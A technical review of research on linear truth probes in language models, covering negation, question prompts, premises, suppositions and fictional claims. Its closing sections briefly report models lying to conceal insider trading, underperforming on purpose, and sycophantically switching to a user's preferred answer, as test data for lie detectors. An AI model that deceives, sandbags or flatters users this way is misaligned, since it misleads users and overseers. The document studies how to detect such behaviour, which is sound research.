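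The paper's description of the early probes as mainly capturing sentence polarity can't be quite right, because all the training sentences are affirmative, so polarity can't separate the true ones from the false. The early probes must use something that "not" doesn't affect, such as whether the clause is true without it or how closely the clause's terms are associated. "Not" starts to change the probes' classifications several layers later.

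Although t_P appears before t_G, the model may compute t_G from t_P or develop both separately from earlier information. Showing a dependence would require changing t_P at layer 7 and measuring the effect on t_G at layer 16. The share of t_P could fall because t_G grows while t_P keeps its length, so the decline doesn't show that later layers erase t_P. The probes also covered only the final token, the full stop. The model might combine the clause with "not" at an earlier token and pass the result to the full stop around layer 12.

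Both groups found two directions at layer 12, but they disagree about whether a finding at that layer describes the whole model.

A probe that transfers to negated sentences can still fail on other kinds of sentences. At layer 25, a probe trained on affirmative sentences about cities worked well on negations and conjunctions, but its performance dropped sharply on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Probes trained on these counting sentences reached an AUROC of about 0.8, so the activations contain some information about whether the count is right. The difficulty begins with lists of three cities, because with two a model can check each city separately without counting.

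### Which models transfer across negation

Levinstein and Herrmann had attributed probes' failure on negated statements to the probes themselves. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argued that weaker language models cause it. They trained probes on affirmative statements about each of the six topics that Bürger and colleagues had used and tested them on negations of the same statements, so any failure would come from the change of polarity and not from missing knowledge. They tried four kinds of classifier (logistic regression, difference of means, a linear support vector machine and a small neural network) and counted a transfer as successful if AUROC exceeded 0.5.

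| Model | Topics with successful transfer, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the choice of classifier made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues concluded that consistent truth directions emerge only in more capable models, where simple probes can find them. A control shows that the probes don't create the direction. On animal statements, probes trained on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

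These data do show a trend with capability, but it could reflect how early a model finishes processing negation as much as whether it ever arrives at a consistent direction. Bao and colleagues read each model at only one layer. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B they chose layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P to be about equal in the instruct version. At such a crossover, a probe should transfer on some topics and reverse on others, and a probe from a few layers later might succeed on all six. Llama-2-7B might likewise process negation in later layers than the one Bao and colleagues examined. In that model, true and false statements separated clearly only for Spanish vocabulary, which gave little basis for choosing a layer.

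A threshold of 0.5 is also generous, since a probe that barely beats chance counts as a success. If a probe fails by scoring below 0.5, that doesn't rule out a direction shared by affirmative and negated statements.

In a much smaller model, a general truth direction exists even though the affirmative one almost completely reverses under negation. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B true and false versions of each fact, in both affirmative and negated form. At layer 14, halfway through the model, the affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on held-out affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction t_G reached 0.954 on the negated facts. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415. If these two directions are equally long, the squared length of the polarity-sensitive direction t_P is about 2.4 times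 that of t_G.

Vicidomini chose layer 14 based on performance on affirmative statements, but the Llama results show that this does not predict what will happen on negated ones. In Llama-3.1-8B the reversal had ended by a similar relative depth, so the crossover seems to occur at different relative depths in different models.

In another test in the same paper, Vicidomini took true–false pairs of both polarities, subtracted the activations within each pair, and found the direction along which these differences were largest overall. This direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. Vicidomini presents this as recovering the polarity direction without labels for which pairs were negated.

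The two-direction model explains why this worked, and suggests that it won't always. An affirmative pair differs by about 2(t_G + t_P) and a negated pair by about 2(t_G − t_P). With equal numbers of each, the average of d dᵀ over the differences d is

4(t_G t_Gᵀ + t_P t_Pᵀ),

because the cross terms cancel. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, the procedure returns whichever is longer. Its output at layer 15 is therefore further evidence that t_P was longer than t_G there. In a layer where t_G had taken the lead, the same procedure should return t_G.

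### Adding a question or a passage

The studies of negation mostly used bare statements. Poulis and colleagues tested whether the direction stays the same when a prompt asks the model to judge the statement. They put "Is the following correct?" before each sentence and "Answer:" after it, then trained new probes on the activation at the colon. For affirmative, negated and conjoined statements about cities, the new directions were almost at right angles to those from bare statements. Different wordings of the request gave similar directions.

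They then varied the added text to find out what caused the change. The two sentences that don't ask about truth made prompts of the same length as the original question did.

| Before the statement | After the statement | Cosine with the probe for bare statements |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" | near 0 for simple facts |
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer." | almost the same as with the colon |
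| "Is the following correct?" | nothing | high |
| "Read the following sentence." | "Answer:" | low in most layers, though higher than with the question |
| "Green table running bright." | "Answer:" | low in most layers, though higher than with the question |

The question alone hardly moved the direction. Adding "Answer:" moved it even after a meaningless sentence, and the question and "Answer:" together moved it most. So the shift depends partly on asking about truth, but only when the prompt also calls for a reply.

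One explanation is that the probes were reading two different things. A probe trained on bare statements reads the activation where the statement ends. After "Answer:", where the model is about to reply, a probe can use anything that makes the model favour "yes" over "no", which need not lie along the same direction as the truth of the statement. Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the models' answers, so their data can't confirm this. One of their prompts fits this explanation less well, because the literal answer to "Are you able to evaluate the following statement according to its truthfulness?" is "yes" whether or not the statement is true, but the prompt gave a similar direction to the other questions. The model may have treated it as a question about the statement.

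The old probes also did better than the right angles suggest. They were logistic probes, and Ying and colleagues had found that raw cosines between logistic probes are a poor guide to transfer. When Poulis and colleagues applied probes for bare statements to the prompts with the question, performance on affirmative and negated sentences fell sharply only at particular layers, but performance on the counting sentences was consistently much lower.

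Asking about truth in the prompt improved some probes' transfer to other tasks. Without the question, a probe trained on two-step sums such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" transferred only weakly to simple facts about cities. With questions in both training and testing, its mean AUROC on those facts was 0.96 at layer 25. Prompts that didn't ask about truth gave no such improvement. In the Gemma models, the question instead improved transfer from sentences about counting to simple facts.

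Bao and colleagues tested whether probes trained on plain affirmative and negated statements also work when the answer depends on a passage. They applied the probes in Llama-3.1-8B to three tasks: science questions with a supporting text, yes-or-no questions about a passage, and summaries of news articles. The incorrect summaries contained claims that human annotators had marked as unfaithful to the article. The probes transferred to all three tasks, and generally did better when the prompt included answer options or worked examples.

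The summaries give the clearest sign that the direction can reflect whether the text supports a statement, since a model is unlikely to remember every detail of a news story. In the other two tasks, the passage and general knowledge will usually favour the same answer, so a probe that tracked only world truth could succeed without using the passage. A test that separates textual support from world truth would need passages that contradict what the model has learned.

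False text elsewhere in the prompt had little effect in a related test. Bao and colleagues gave the model five worked examples before a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The probes did about equally well on the final answer whether all five examples were correct or the last three were wrong. If Ravfogel and colleagues are right that truth directions help a model predict whether accurate text will follow, one might have expected the wrong answers to affect the probes more.

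### Interventions on negation

None of these results shows what the model does with the directions. Several 2026 studies changed activations involved in negation and observed the effect on the output. They intervened on quantities that a model could use to work out whether a negated sentence is true, but not on t_G or t_P.

One of these quantities is polarity, meaning whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) computed a negation direction by averaging the difference in activations between negated and affirmative sentences, such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight" and "We will finish the chapter tonight". They then added a multiple of this direction to the source sentence's activations while the model translated. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, adding the direction to affirmative English sentences produced a negated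 translation in 98 per cent of cases, and subtracting it from negated sentences removed the negation in 88 per cent. Random directions usually had no effect. Across six models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the directions from English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese had cosine similarities between 0.48 and 0.82, and a direction from one language generally worked in the others.

This direction separates negated from affirmative sentences whether they are true or false, so it differs from t_P. In the two-direction model, it is part of the shift in the average activation μ between the two polarities. Nguyen and colleagues tested only translation, and their experiment establishes that models use a linear representation of polarity for that task. If models also use it to judge truth, adding the direction to the activations for "Paris is in Japan" should raise the sentence's score along t_G in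 later layers.

Other interventions traced how "not" reaches the end of the prompt, where the model answers. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, first carried "not" to the position of "amphibian" and then, in the middle layers, carried a combined representation of "not amphibian" to the end of the prompt. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly indirect route in Gemma 3 12B for questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" The effect of "not" first passed through the words that specify the kind of answer, at layers 8 to 11, and reached the final token at layers 22 to 25. Subtracting the average change caused by negation from the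 final token's representation restored the answer given without "not" in up to 48.6 per cent of cases.

Both studies examined how models choose an answer, and neither measured a truth direction. But the timing they found agrees with the stage reading of Poulis and colleagues, since the effect of "not" reaches the final token only after several layers of processing at other tokens. This timing also supports the possibility that some of the combining happens at tokens other than the full stop.

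A correct representation in the middle layers need not produce a correct answer. Adding "not" shifted Llama-3.1-8B's preference in the right direction for 97.4 per cent of Zhou and colleagues' prompts, yet the model preferred the right answer for only 50.5 per cent of the negated ones. Attention in later layers promoted words associated with the negated concept, and switching it off raised accuracy to 67.8 per cent. So t_G could separate true from false at layer 16 while the model still gives wrong answers about the same sentences.

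Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, come closest to intervening on truth. Their prompts give one or more assumptions, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". The model must answer T if the claim has to be true, F if it has to be false and U if the assumptions don't settle it. They hypothesize that the model checks whether an assumption describes the same event as the claim and, if so, compares their polarities. The relative polarity is the product p_i·p_c, where p_i is the assumption's polarity and p_c is the claim's, each +1 or −1. A product of +1 gives T and −1 gives F. An assumption about another event has no effect.

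To test this, they searched for a 64-dimensional subspace for each quantity in Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. They took the activation h_b from one prompt and replaced its part in the subspace with the corresponding part of h_s, from a second prompt:

h = h_b + BBᵀ(h_s − h_b),

where the columns of B span the subspace. A swap succeeded if the model then gave the answer that the hypothesis predicts. The table gives success rates in Qwen3-8B at the best layer for each position, taking the lowest rate across the control conditions.

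| Quantity | End of the claim | After "Answer:" |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the claim | 88.1% (layer 14) | 13.3% (layer 22) |
| Polarity of the assumption | 70.2% (layer 16) | 15.3% (layer 22) |
| Same event or not | 90.7% (layer 16) | 62.9% (layer 22) |
| Relative polarity | 99.9% (layer 18) | 99.3% (layer 24) |

The separate polarities could be identified mainly at the end of the claim, while the result of comparing them remained effective up to the answer. The subspace for relative polarity was learned only from "did not", but it also worked for "never", "failed to" and "it is not the case that".

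This comparison has the same form as the XOR that gives the truth of a negated statement from the truth of its clause. For "Paris is not in Japan", the model must recall whether Paris is in Japan, whereas here the assumption gives the truth of the clause.

However, the interventions don't separate truth from the answer the model gives. Whenever the events match, a relative polarity of +1 goes with the answer T, so swapping the subspace might only transfer the decision to answer T. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish these possibilities. The subspace also failed to transfer from prompts whose events didn't match. When such a prompt had the same relative polarity as the original, the swap should have left the answer unchanged, but the two models kept their original answer in only 0.1 to 13.5 per cent of cases. Doan and colleagues did not compare any of their subspaces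 with t_G or t_P. Also, whether John visited PlaceA can be answered only from the prompt.

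## Statements that follow a premise or a supposition

A premise can change how a reader should interpret the sentence that follows. For example, "In New York, days are shortest in December" is true in the actual world, but a reader may call it false if it follows "December is not during the winter for New York", because it no longer fits the situation the text describes. Schouten and colleagues, who discuss this pair, measured how premises affect a probe's score for the next sentence. They then tested whether changing a premise's activations also affects that score.

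### What each reading of a false premise predicts

Schouten and colleagues distinguish three quantities that a probe's score for a hypothesis might estimate. A prior belief is the probability the model assigns to the hypothesis when no premise is present. A conditional belief is the probability it assigns if the premise is taken as true. A marginal belief combines the case where the premise is true and the case where it is false, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it.

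Invented numbers for the New York pair show how these differ. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.95 to December being a winter month in New York, and gives the claim about short days 0.98 if it is and 0.10 if it isn't. The model's prior belief in the claim about short days is then 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.10, or about 0.94.

| How the model treats the premise | Score after "December is during the winter" | Score after "December is not during the winter" |
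|---|---|---|
| Relies on its own view (marginal belief) | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Takes the premise as given (conditional belief) | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Averages the two | 0.96 | 0.52 |

By the rules of probability, the marginal belief equals the prior, so an ideal reasoner's score in the first row would not change. A language model's score might change, for example if text about winter made the model more likely to use what it has learned about daylight.

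After the false premise, a score of 0.10 is correct if the probe is meant to measure truth in the frame, and a score of 0.94 is correct if it is meant to measure world truth. Someone checking whether a summary is faithful to an article wants truth in the frame. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) describes linear probes trained for this purpose, with labels for whether the source text supports each span of the output. In Gemma-2-9B, they reached an F1 score (a measure of detection accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.98 on news summaries, but only 0.70 on a set of synthetic contradictions. In a lie detector, measuring truth in the frame would be a weakness, because a false premise earlier in the prompt could raise the score of a false answer.

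A model may represent both whether a statement follows from a premise and whether it is true in the world. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that linear probes on Mistral-7B can detect both what a character in a story believes and what an all-knowing observer would believe. So even when a probe's output follows the premise, the model may still represent what is true in the world.

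### Affirming, denying and scrambling the premises

Schouten and colleagues used two datasets. EntailmentBank combines grade-school science questions with facts that support the right answer. One question concerns the month with the shortest period of daylight in New York, with December and June as the options. The prompt then lists supporting facts, each with a verdict, as in 'The statement "December is during the winter for New York" is correct.' The hypothesis comes last and also carries a verdict: 'Answering the question with "(B) June" is incorrect.'

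They denied a premise by changing its verdict from "correct" to "incorrect" rather than by inserting "not" into it, because "four children are not playing in some water" still presupposes that there are four children.

The second dataset, SNLI, pairs captions with claims about the same pictures. For example, the caption "Four children are playing in some water" supports the claim "The children are wet." The model is not given the picture, so its only evidence about a particular claim is the caption and the claim's wording.

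They trained probes on Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and two versions of OLMo-7B, one of them instruction-tuned, using the activation at the full stop after the verdict on the hypothesis. They used difference of means, logistic regression, CCS and a new variant of CCS called contrast-consistent reflection (CCR). They fitted the logistic probe to the difference between the activations for the "correct" and "incorrect" versions of each hypothesis, which removes whatever the two versions share.

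CCR also needs no truth labels. It looks for a mirror plane in activation space that turns one version's activation into the other's. If θ is a unit vector at right angles to the plane, CCR minimises the average of

|x⁺ − (I − 2θθᵀ)x⁻|².

Expanding the square gives |x⁺ − x⁻|² + 4(θ·x⁺)(θ·x⁻). Only the second term depends on θ, so CCR finds the direction along which the two scores in each pair have the most negative average product. Like CCS, it could therefore find a direction that separates the words "correct" and "incorrect" instead of true and false. This may be why its best accuracy in Llama2-7B was only 63 per cent when trained on EntailmentBank hypotheses without premises.

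Schouten and colleagues trained each kind of probe once on hypotheses alone and once on hypotheses with affirmed premises. They expected the probes trained on hypotheses alone to detect prior beliefs, if the model represents those separately. The table gives average scores in Llama2-7B on EntailmentBank, where right answers follow from the affirmed premises and wrong answers contradict them. Each probe's scores come from the layer where it was most accurate.

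| Probe | Right answers, premises affirmed | Wrong answers, premises affirmed | Right answers, premises denied | Wrong answers, premises denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, trained without premises | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Difference of means, trained without premises | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Logistic, trained with premises | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Difference of means, trained with premises | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
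| Model's own probability of "correct" | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

Even probes trained without premises responded to premises. In Llama2-7B, they seemed to do so at every layer where they were more accurate than chance, so none of these probes isolated a prior belief. With affirmed premises, the logistic probe trained without premises was 93 per cent accurate, compared with 80 per cent for the model's own choice between "correct" and "incorrect".

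The premises in EntailmentBank are true, so denying them puts false premises in front of the hypothesis. Right answers still scored higher on average than wrong ones, but the gap shrank. It fell from 0.54 to 0.18 for the logistic probe trained without premises, and from 0.70 to 0.03 for the difference of means trained with premises.

That is less informative about the direction than it looks, because denying a reason for an answer need not make the opposite answer true. It roughly does in the New York example, where the prompt denies both that the city is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter, and those denials together point to June. But another question is why fog reduces visibility, and denying that fog is made of water droplets doesn't make the alternative explanation correct. The averages combine both kinds of question, although a probe that followed truth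 in the frame perfectly would reverse on the first and might be undecided on the second.

### The coherence errors

To measure how consistently a probe uses premises, Schouten and colleagues defined four error scores. Each is a multiple of the premise effect, which is the change in a hypothesis's score when an affirmed premise comes before it:

PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h).

The first error, E1, is the size of the change in the score caused by a premise with randomly replaced letters, divided by the size of PE. E2 is the same ratio for an irrelevant premise. Both should be 0. A value of 1 means that the random-letter or irrelevant premise moved the score as far as the real premise did.

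The other two errors concern denied premises. They are easier to read with a ratio that the paper doesn't define, the effect of denying the premise divided by the effect of affirming it:

r = (p(h; q⁻) − p(h)) / (p(h; q⁺) − p(h)).

Then E3 = max(r, 0) and E4 = |1 − r|. If the model takes premises as given, a denial should not move the score in the same direction as an affirmation, so r should be 0 or negative and E3 should be 0. If the model relies on its own estimate of whether the premise is true, a denial and an affirmation should have the same effect, so r should be 1 and E4 should be 0. No probe can satisfy both conditions, so a low value of either E3 or E4 is a sign of coherence.

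| Dataset and probe (Llama2-7B) | E1, scrambled premise | E2, irrelevant premise | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, logistic, trained without premises | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| EntailmentBank, difference of means, trained without premises | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| EntailmentBank, logistic, trained with premises | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| EntailmentBank, difference of means, trained with premises | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 1.26 |
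| SNLI, logistic, trained with premises | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| SNLI, difference of means, trained with premises | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

Meaningless strings of letters moved the first probe's score about as far as the real premises did. Training with premises roughly halved this error. The larger model, Llama2-13B, was no better, with an E1 of 1.80 for logistic regression and 1.48 for the difference of means when the probes were trained on EntailmentBank without premises.

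Part of E2 may not be an error, because the irrelevant premises for EntailmentBank are ones that its creators had ranked as possibly useful but left out of the explanation. For the fog question, they include "Clouds / dusts block visible light", which has some bearing on visibility, unlike scrambled letters.

E1 and E2 use absolute changes, so we can't tell from them whether irrelevant text changes the ranking of true and false hypotheses. If a scrambled premise raised every score by the same amount, it would only shift the threshold. It would do more damage if it raised some scores and lowered others. Irrelevant text matters in practice because most real prompts contain some, and Lampinen and colleagues found that scores can also change over a long conversation.

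The two datasets give different results for denied premises. On EntailmentBank, the difference of means trained with premises had an E3 near 0 and an E4 of 1.26, so r was typically about −0.26. Denying a premise moved the score about a quarter as far as affirming it, in the opposite direction, which is close to taking the premises as given.

On SNLI, r was about 0.6, meaning that denying a caption moved the score in the same direction as affirming it, and more than half as far. With the logistic probe trained with premises, claims that follow from the caption averaged 0.93 after an affirmed caption and 0.77 after a denied one. The model's own view of the caption can't explain this, because it has no picture to compare with the caption. The probe may have responded to the similarity between the caption and the claim, and only partly to whether the caption was affirmed or denied. Or the model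 may have taken the denial as correcting a detail. For example, if "Four children are playing in some water" is incorrect because there are five children, the children are probably still wet.

In the later layers of OLMo-7B-Instruct, the probe's score depended much more on whether the prompt affirmed or denied the premise than in the base model. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true.

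### Moving a premise along the truth direction

The first experiment shows that premises affect the score of a hypothesis, but not how. In their second experiment, Schouten and colleagues tested whether a premise's own position along the truth direction plays a part. They changed activations in layers 8 to 14 of Llama2-13B, at each affirmed premise's verdict and the full stop after it, and moved them along the truth direction towards false. Then they measured the change in the hypothesis's score along the same direction:

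p(h; do(q⁺ − θ)) − p(h; q⁺).

The experiment used the directions learned with premises. The training data contained each hypothesis with both verdicts, so in the two-direction model of negation, the polarity-sensitive part cancels and the difference of means lies along the general truth direction, t_G. The experiment therefore tests a general truth direction more directly than the interventions on negation do.

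Moving affirmed premises towards false lowered the scores of hypotheses that follow from them and raised the scores of hypotheses that contradict them. The largest change was a drop of about ten percentage points. The logistic direction had a smaller effect than the difference-of-means and CCR directions.

The hypotheses moved in opposite directions according to their logical relation to the premise, as they should if the model uses the premise's represented truth to evaluate what follows. This rules out the explanation that later tokens merely copied part of the shift from the premise, which would have moved all hypotheses the same way. Every shift was also the same size, so the weaker effect of the logistic direction suggests that the direction of the shift mattered, not just its size.

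Still, ten points is a modest effect. In the same model, changing the premises' verdicts in the text from "correct" to "incorrect" lowered the average score of right answers by 26 to 28 points for the difference of means and CCR. The intervention may have missed part of the truth information because it covered only seven layers and two positions per premise. The model may also have used the word "correct" in ways that don't involve the truth direction.

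### How a passage turns and stretches the truth vector

A fixed probe's score can change because the statement's activation has moved along the original truth direction or because the direction itself has changed. Adarsh and colleagues examined whether the direction changes. They gave the model a claim and told it which answer to write, "Yes" to support the claim or "No" to refute it. They did this with and without a relevant passage, for four prompts per claim, and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. A claim's truth vector is the true answer's activation minus the false answer's. They compared the vector's direction and length with and without the passage.

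The claims came from four datasets. Three cover fact-checks, film synopses and corporate lobbying. GPT-4 wrote the evidence for the fourth, ConflictQA, which has one passage that agrees with what a model probably learned in training and another that contradicts it.

In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, the angle began to fall from near 90 degrees around layer 9 and reached its minimum near layer 15. In Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, it began to fall at layers 14 to 16 and reached its minimum at layers 20 to 25. It then mostly levelled off, but with contradicting passages and with political fact-checks, it rose again in every model except SmolLM3-3B.

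Adarsh and colleagues also replaced the relevant passage with five kinds of random text: random characters, random words, grammatical nonsense, Wikipedia paragraphs, and passages belonging to other claims. The table shows, for the final layer, how many more degrees the relevant passage turned the vector than random text did. Each range covers the five kinds of random text, and a negative number means random text turned the vector further.

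| Model | Passage contradicts what the model is likely to have learned | Passage agrees with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 to 22.4 | −10.3 to 2.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 12.5 to 16.7 | 0.1 to 4.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.8 to 8.5 | −9.1 to −1.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2.0 to 4.9 | −3.1 to 1.7 |

Relevance alone therefore did not turn the vector much on these claims. In the two larger models, contradiction did.

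Passages also changed the vector's length. In Llama's final layer, the vector was on average 1.01 to 1.34 times as long with the passage as without it, across the eight subsets of the data. In Mistral, the range was 0.85 to 1.18. In the smaller models, relevant and random text differed mainly in their effect on length. In SmolLM3-3B, relevant text lengthened the vector more than random text did in 39 of 40 comparisons, but usually turned it less.

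These angles don't show whether truth follows the passage or the world, because each vector combines two differences. The first, w, is the difference between being about to write "Yes" and being about to write "No". The second, t, is the difference between a true answer and a false one. The vector is w + t for a true claim and −w + t for a false claim, since "No" is the true answer to a false claim. Swapping the true and false labels would reverse a claim's vector both with and without the passage, so the angle between the two vectors would stay the same.

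Suppose that a passage contradicts a true claim and the model's standard of truth follows the passage completely. The vector changes from w + t to w − t. If the two parts are at right angles, the cosine between the old and new vectors is

(|w|² − |t|²) / (|w|² + |t|²).

If w is twice as long as t, the cosine is 0.6 and the angle is 53 degrees, even though the truth part has fully reversed. This calculation is not in the paper, but it shows that the truth part can flip even when the angle is well below 90 degrees. The extra turn caused by contradicting passages would be expected if the truth part followed the passage, but it could also come from another effect of the conflict, such as a difference between writing an answer that the passage supports and one that it doesn't. Averaging the vectors over equal numbers of true and false claims before measuring the angle would cancel w and isolate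 t.

The comparison also covers only claims for which the model followed the instruction in all four prompts. Llama followed the instruction for 51 per cent of claims with contradicting passages and 41 per cent with agreeing ones, so the ConflictQA angles come from a selected group of claims. Adarsh and colleagues note that their analysis is correlational and that the models may lack some of the knowledge ConflictQA assumes.

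### Premises introduced by "suppose that"

Neither group used suppositions. The premises in EntailmentBank and SNLI are marked "correct" or "incorrect", and the passages in ConflictQA are evidence for or against a claim. The question-answering passages and news articles on which Bao and colleagues tested their probes are not suppositions either. No published study appears to have tested a truth probe on statements introduced by "suppose that", "imagine that" or "if it were". The evidence about hypotheticals therefore comes from asserted premises, and truth probes may behave differently on suppositions.

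An asserted falsehood conflicts with what the model has learned, and the model can follow the text, its own knowledge or something in between. A supposition creates no such conflict because it makes no claim about the actual world. A model can use "Suppose that December is not during the winter for New York" to work out what follows, and still treat December as a winter month once the supposition ends. A score halfway between what the text implies and what the model has learned would make sense after a doubtful assertion but not after a clear supposition.

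Ravfogel and colleagues' account of why truth directions emerge also suggests a difference between asserting a falsehood and supposing one. If the direction helps a model predict whether accurate text will follow, a false assertion is evidence that more falsehoods may follow, but a false supposition is not, since accurate writers often make false suppositions.

However, models may not process the wording of suppositions reliably. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) reports that models struggle with hypothetical statements. It explains that conditionals and words such as "might" introduce alternative scenarios, while plain affirmative and negative statements involve only one. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) tested five earlier language models on counterfactual conditionals. The models consistently overrode real-world knowledge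 when the conditional called for it, but in most of them simple word cues explained much of the effect. Only GPT-3 was sensitive to the finer meaning of counterfactual wording, and word associations influenced it too. A change in a probe's score after "if" could likewise come from the words in the premise rather than from the fact that it is supposed.

Two studies of models' internal processing come close to the missing experiment. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) uses prompts that stipulate a falsehood, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google", followed by the opening of the same sentence. It traces how strongly the model favours "Google" or "Apple" as the next word, but does not test which statements the model represents as true. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) examines how models represent the difference between probable, improbable and impossible events, but an event's plausibility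 is separate from whether a text supposes it.

A direct test could present the same false premise as an assertion, a supposition and an "if" clause. After each, it would score one sentence inside the frame ("In that case, days in New York are shortest in December") and one outside it ("In reality, days in New York are shortest in December"). A direction that tracks world truth should score both sentences high, while one that tracks truth in the frame should score the first low and the second high. Reversing the premise would control for word cues, because a probe that responds only to the shared words "December" and "New York" should give similar scores whether or not the premise puts December in winter.

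## Statements about fictional worlds

A supposition has to appear in the prompt, but language models' training data already covers many fictional worlds, in novels, reviews and fan encyclopedias. Researchers can therefore test a truth probe on a sentence such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" without supplying a story. Ying and colleagues included sentences like this in a comparison of five kinds of truth, and probes trained on ordinary facts also separated true claims about fiction from false ones. To interpret this result, we need to know what a sentence about Frodo means, and whether the probe would still classify statements by what is true in the story if the story contradicted a fact about the real world.

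### Five kinds of truth in one model

Some studies report a truth direction that works across topics, while others report a separate direction for each topic. Ying and colleagues argue that both can be right. Under their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, a model's activations contain some directions that separate true from false for every kind of statement, some that do so for only one kind, and some that do so for several but not all. A probe trained on one kind of statement learns a mixture of these directions, so it may fail on other kinds even though a broader direction exists.

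Their dataset, FLEED, takes its name from the initials of its five kinds of truth.

| Kind | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional | "Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers." | "Captain America's real name is Tony Stark." |
| Logical | "99 < 100." | "99 < 90." |
| Empirical | "Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes." | "Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes." |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information", then "This is not wrong." | The same action, then "This is wrong." |
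| Definitional | "Water is a chemical compound with the formula H₂O." | "Water is a chemical compound with the formula CO₂." |

Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote about 600 true and 600 false claims of each kind except ethical, and the researchers removed poor or ambiguous ones. They took 4,000 ethical examples from an existing dataset of moral judgments. Each fictional, logical, empirical or definitional claim appears as the model's reply to the request "Please tell me a fact."

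The main experiments used logistic probes at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Ying and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole reply, whereas most of the studies described so far probe the last token. They chose the layer and the type of probe based on how well probes transferred among the five kinds, which probably inflates the transfer results a little.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of truth it was trained on. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds also transferred well to the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical facts. Results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes transferred more selectively to lies that the models had produced themselves. Those lies came from earlier tests in which a model had reasons to conceal insider trading, underperform on purpose or lie in a role.

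Negated claims in the dataset are mostly false, because Gemini produced the false claims by rewriting true ones, sometimes by inserting "not" or "no", as in "Peter Pan cannot fly." This is a weakness, since a probe could do somewhat better just by detecting negation. Negation can't account for the whole result, though, because many of the false claims change a name or a number instead. Also, in the ethical set, "This is not wrong" is true of some actions and false of others.

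### Lies that depend on what the user expects

The same probes did little better than chance on two further datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One of them contains sycophantic answers. Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics with no added context, and took its answers as its true beliefs. They then asked again as a user who claimed expertise, such as a Stanford physics professor, and who named a preferred answer. The model switched to the user's answer in 8.5 per cent of cases. They paired each of these cases with one in which the same user preferred the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both, so a probe can't succeed by detecting agreement.

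Later training seems to have made sycophantic answers harder to detect. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth had an AUROC on sycophancy of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.62 in the chat version. These probes used stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights) than the ones that scored 0.55. In the 8-billion-parameter model, AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59. In two Qwen models, it fell only with the stronger penalty.

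The other dataset places true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell's collection after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." A user who writes this expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues count a false statement as honest and a true one as a lie. The prompt doesn't determine which falsehood the model should produce, unlike an instruction to reverse particular answers.

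Because of these labels, a probe that followed world truth would have an AUROC near 0 on this set, and one that followed the user's expectation would score near 1. The probes trained on FLEED scored 0.55, so they followed neither. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set itself scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds, which means it ranked a false statement above a true one about 72 per cent of the time. This partial reversal is what one would expect, since the probe's training examples labelled false statements as the honest ones.

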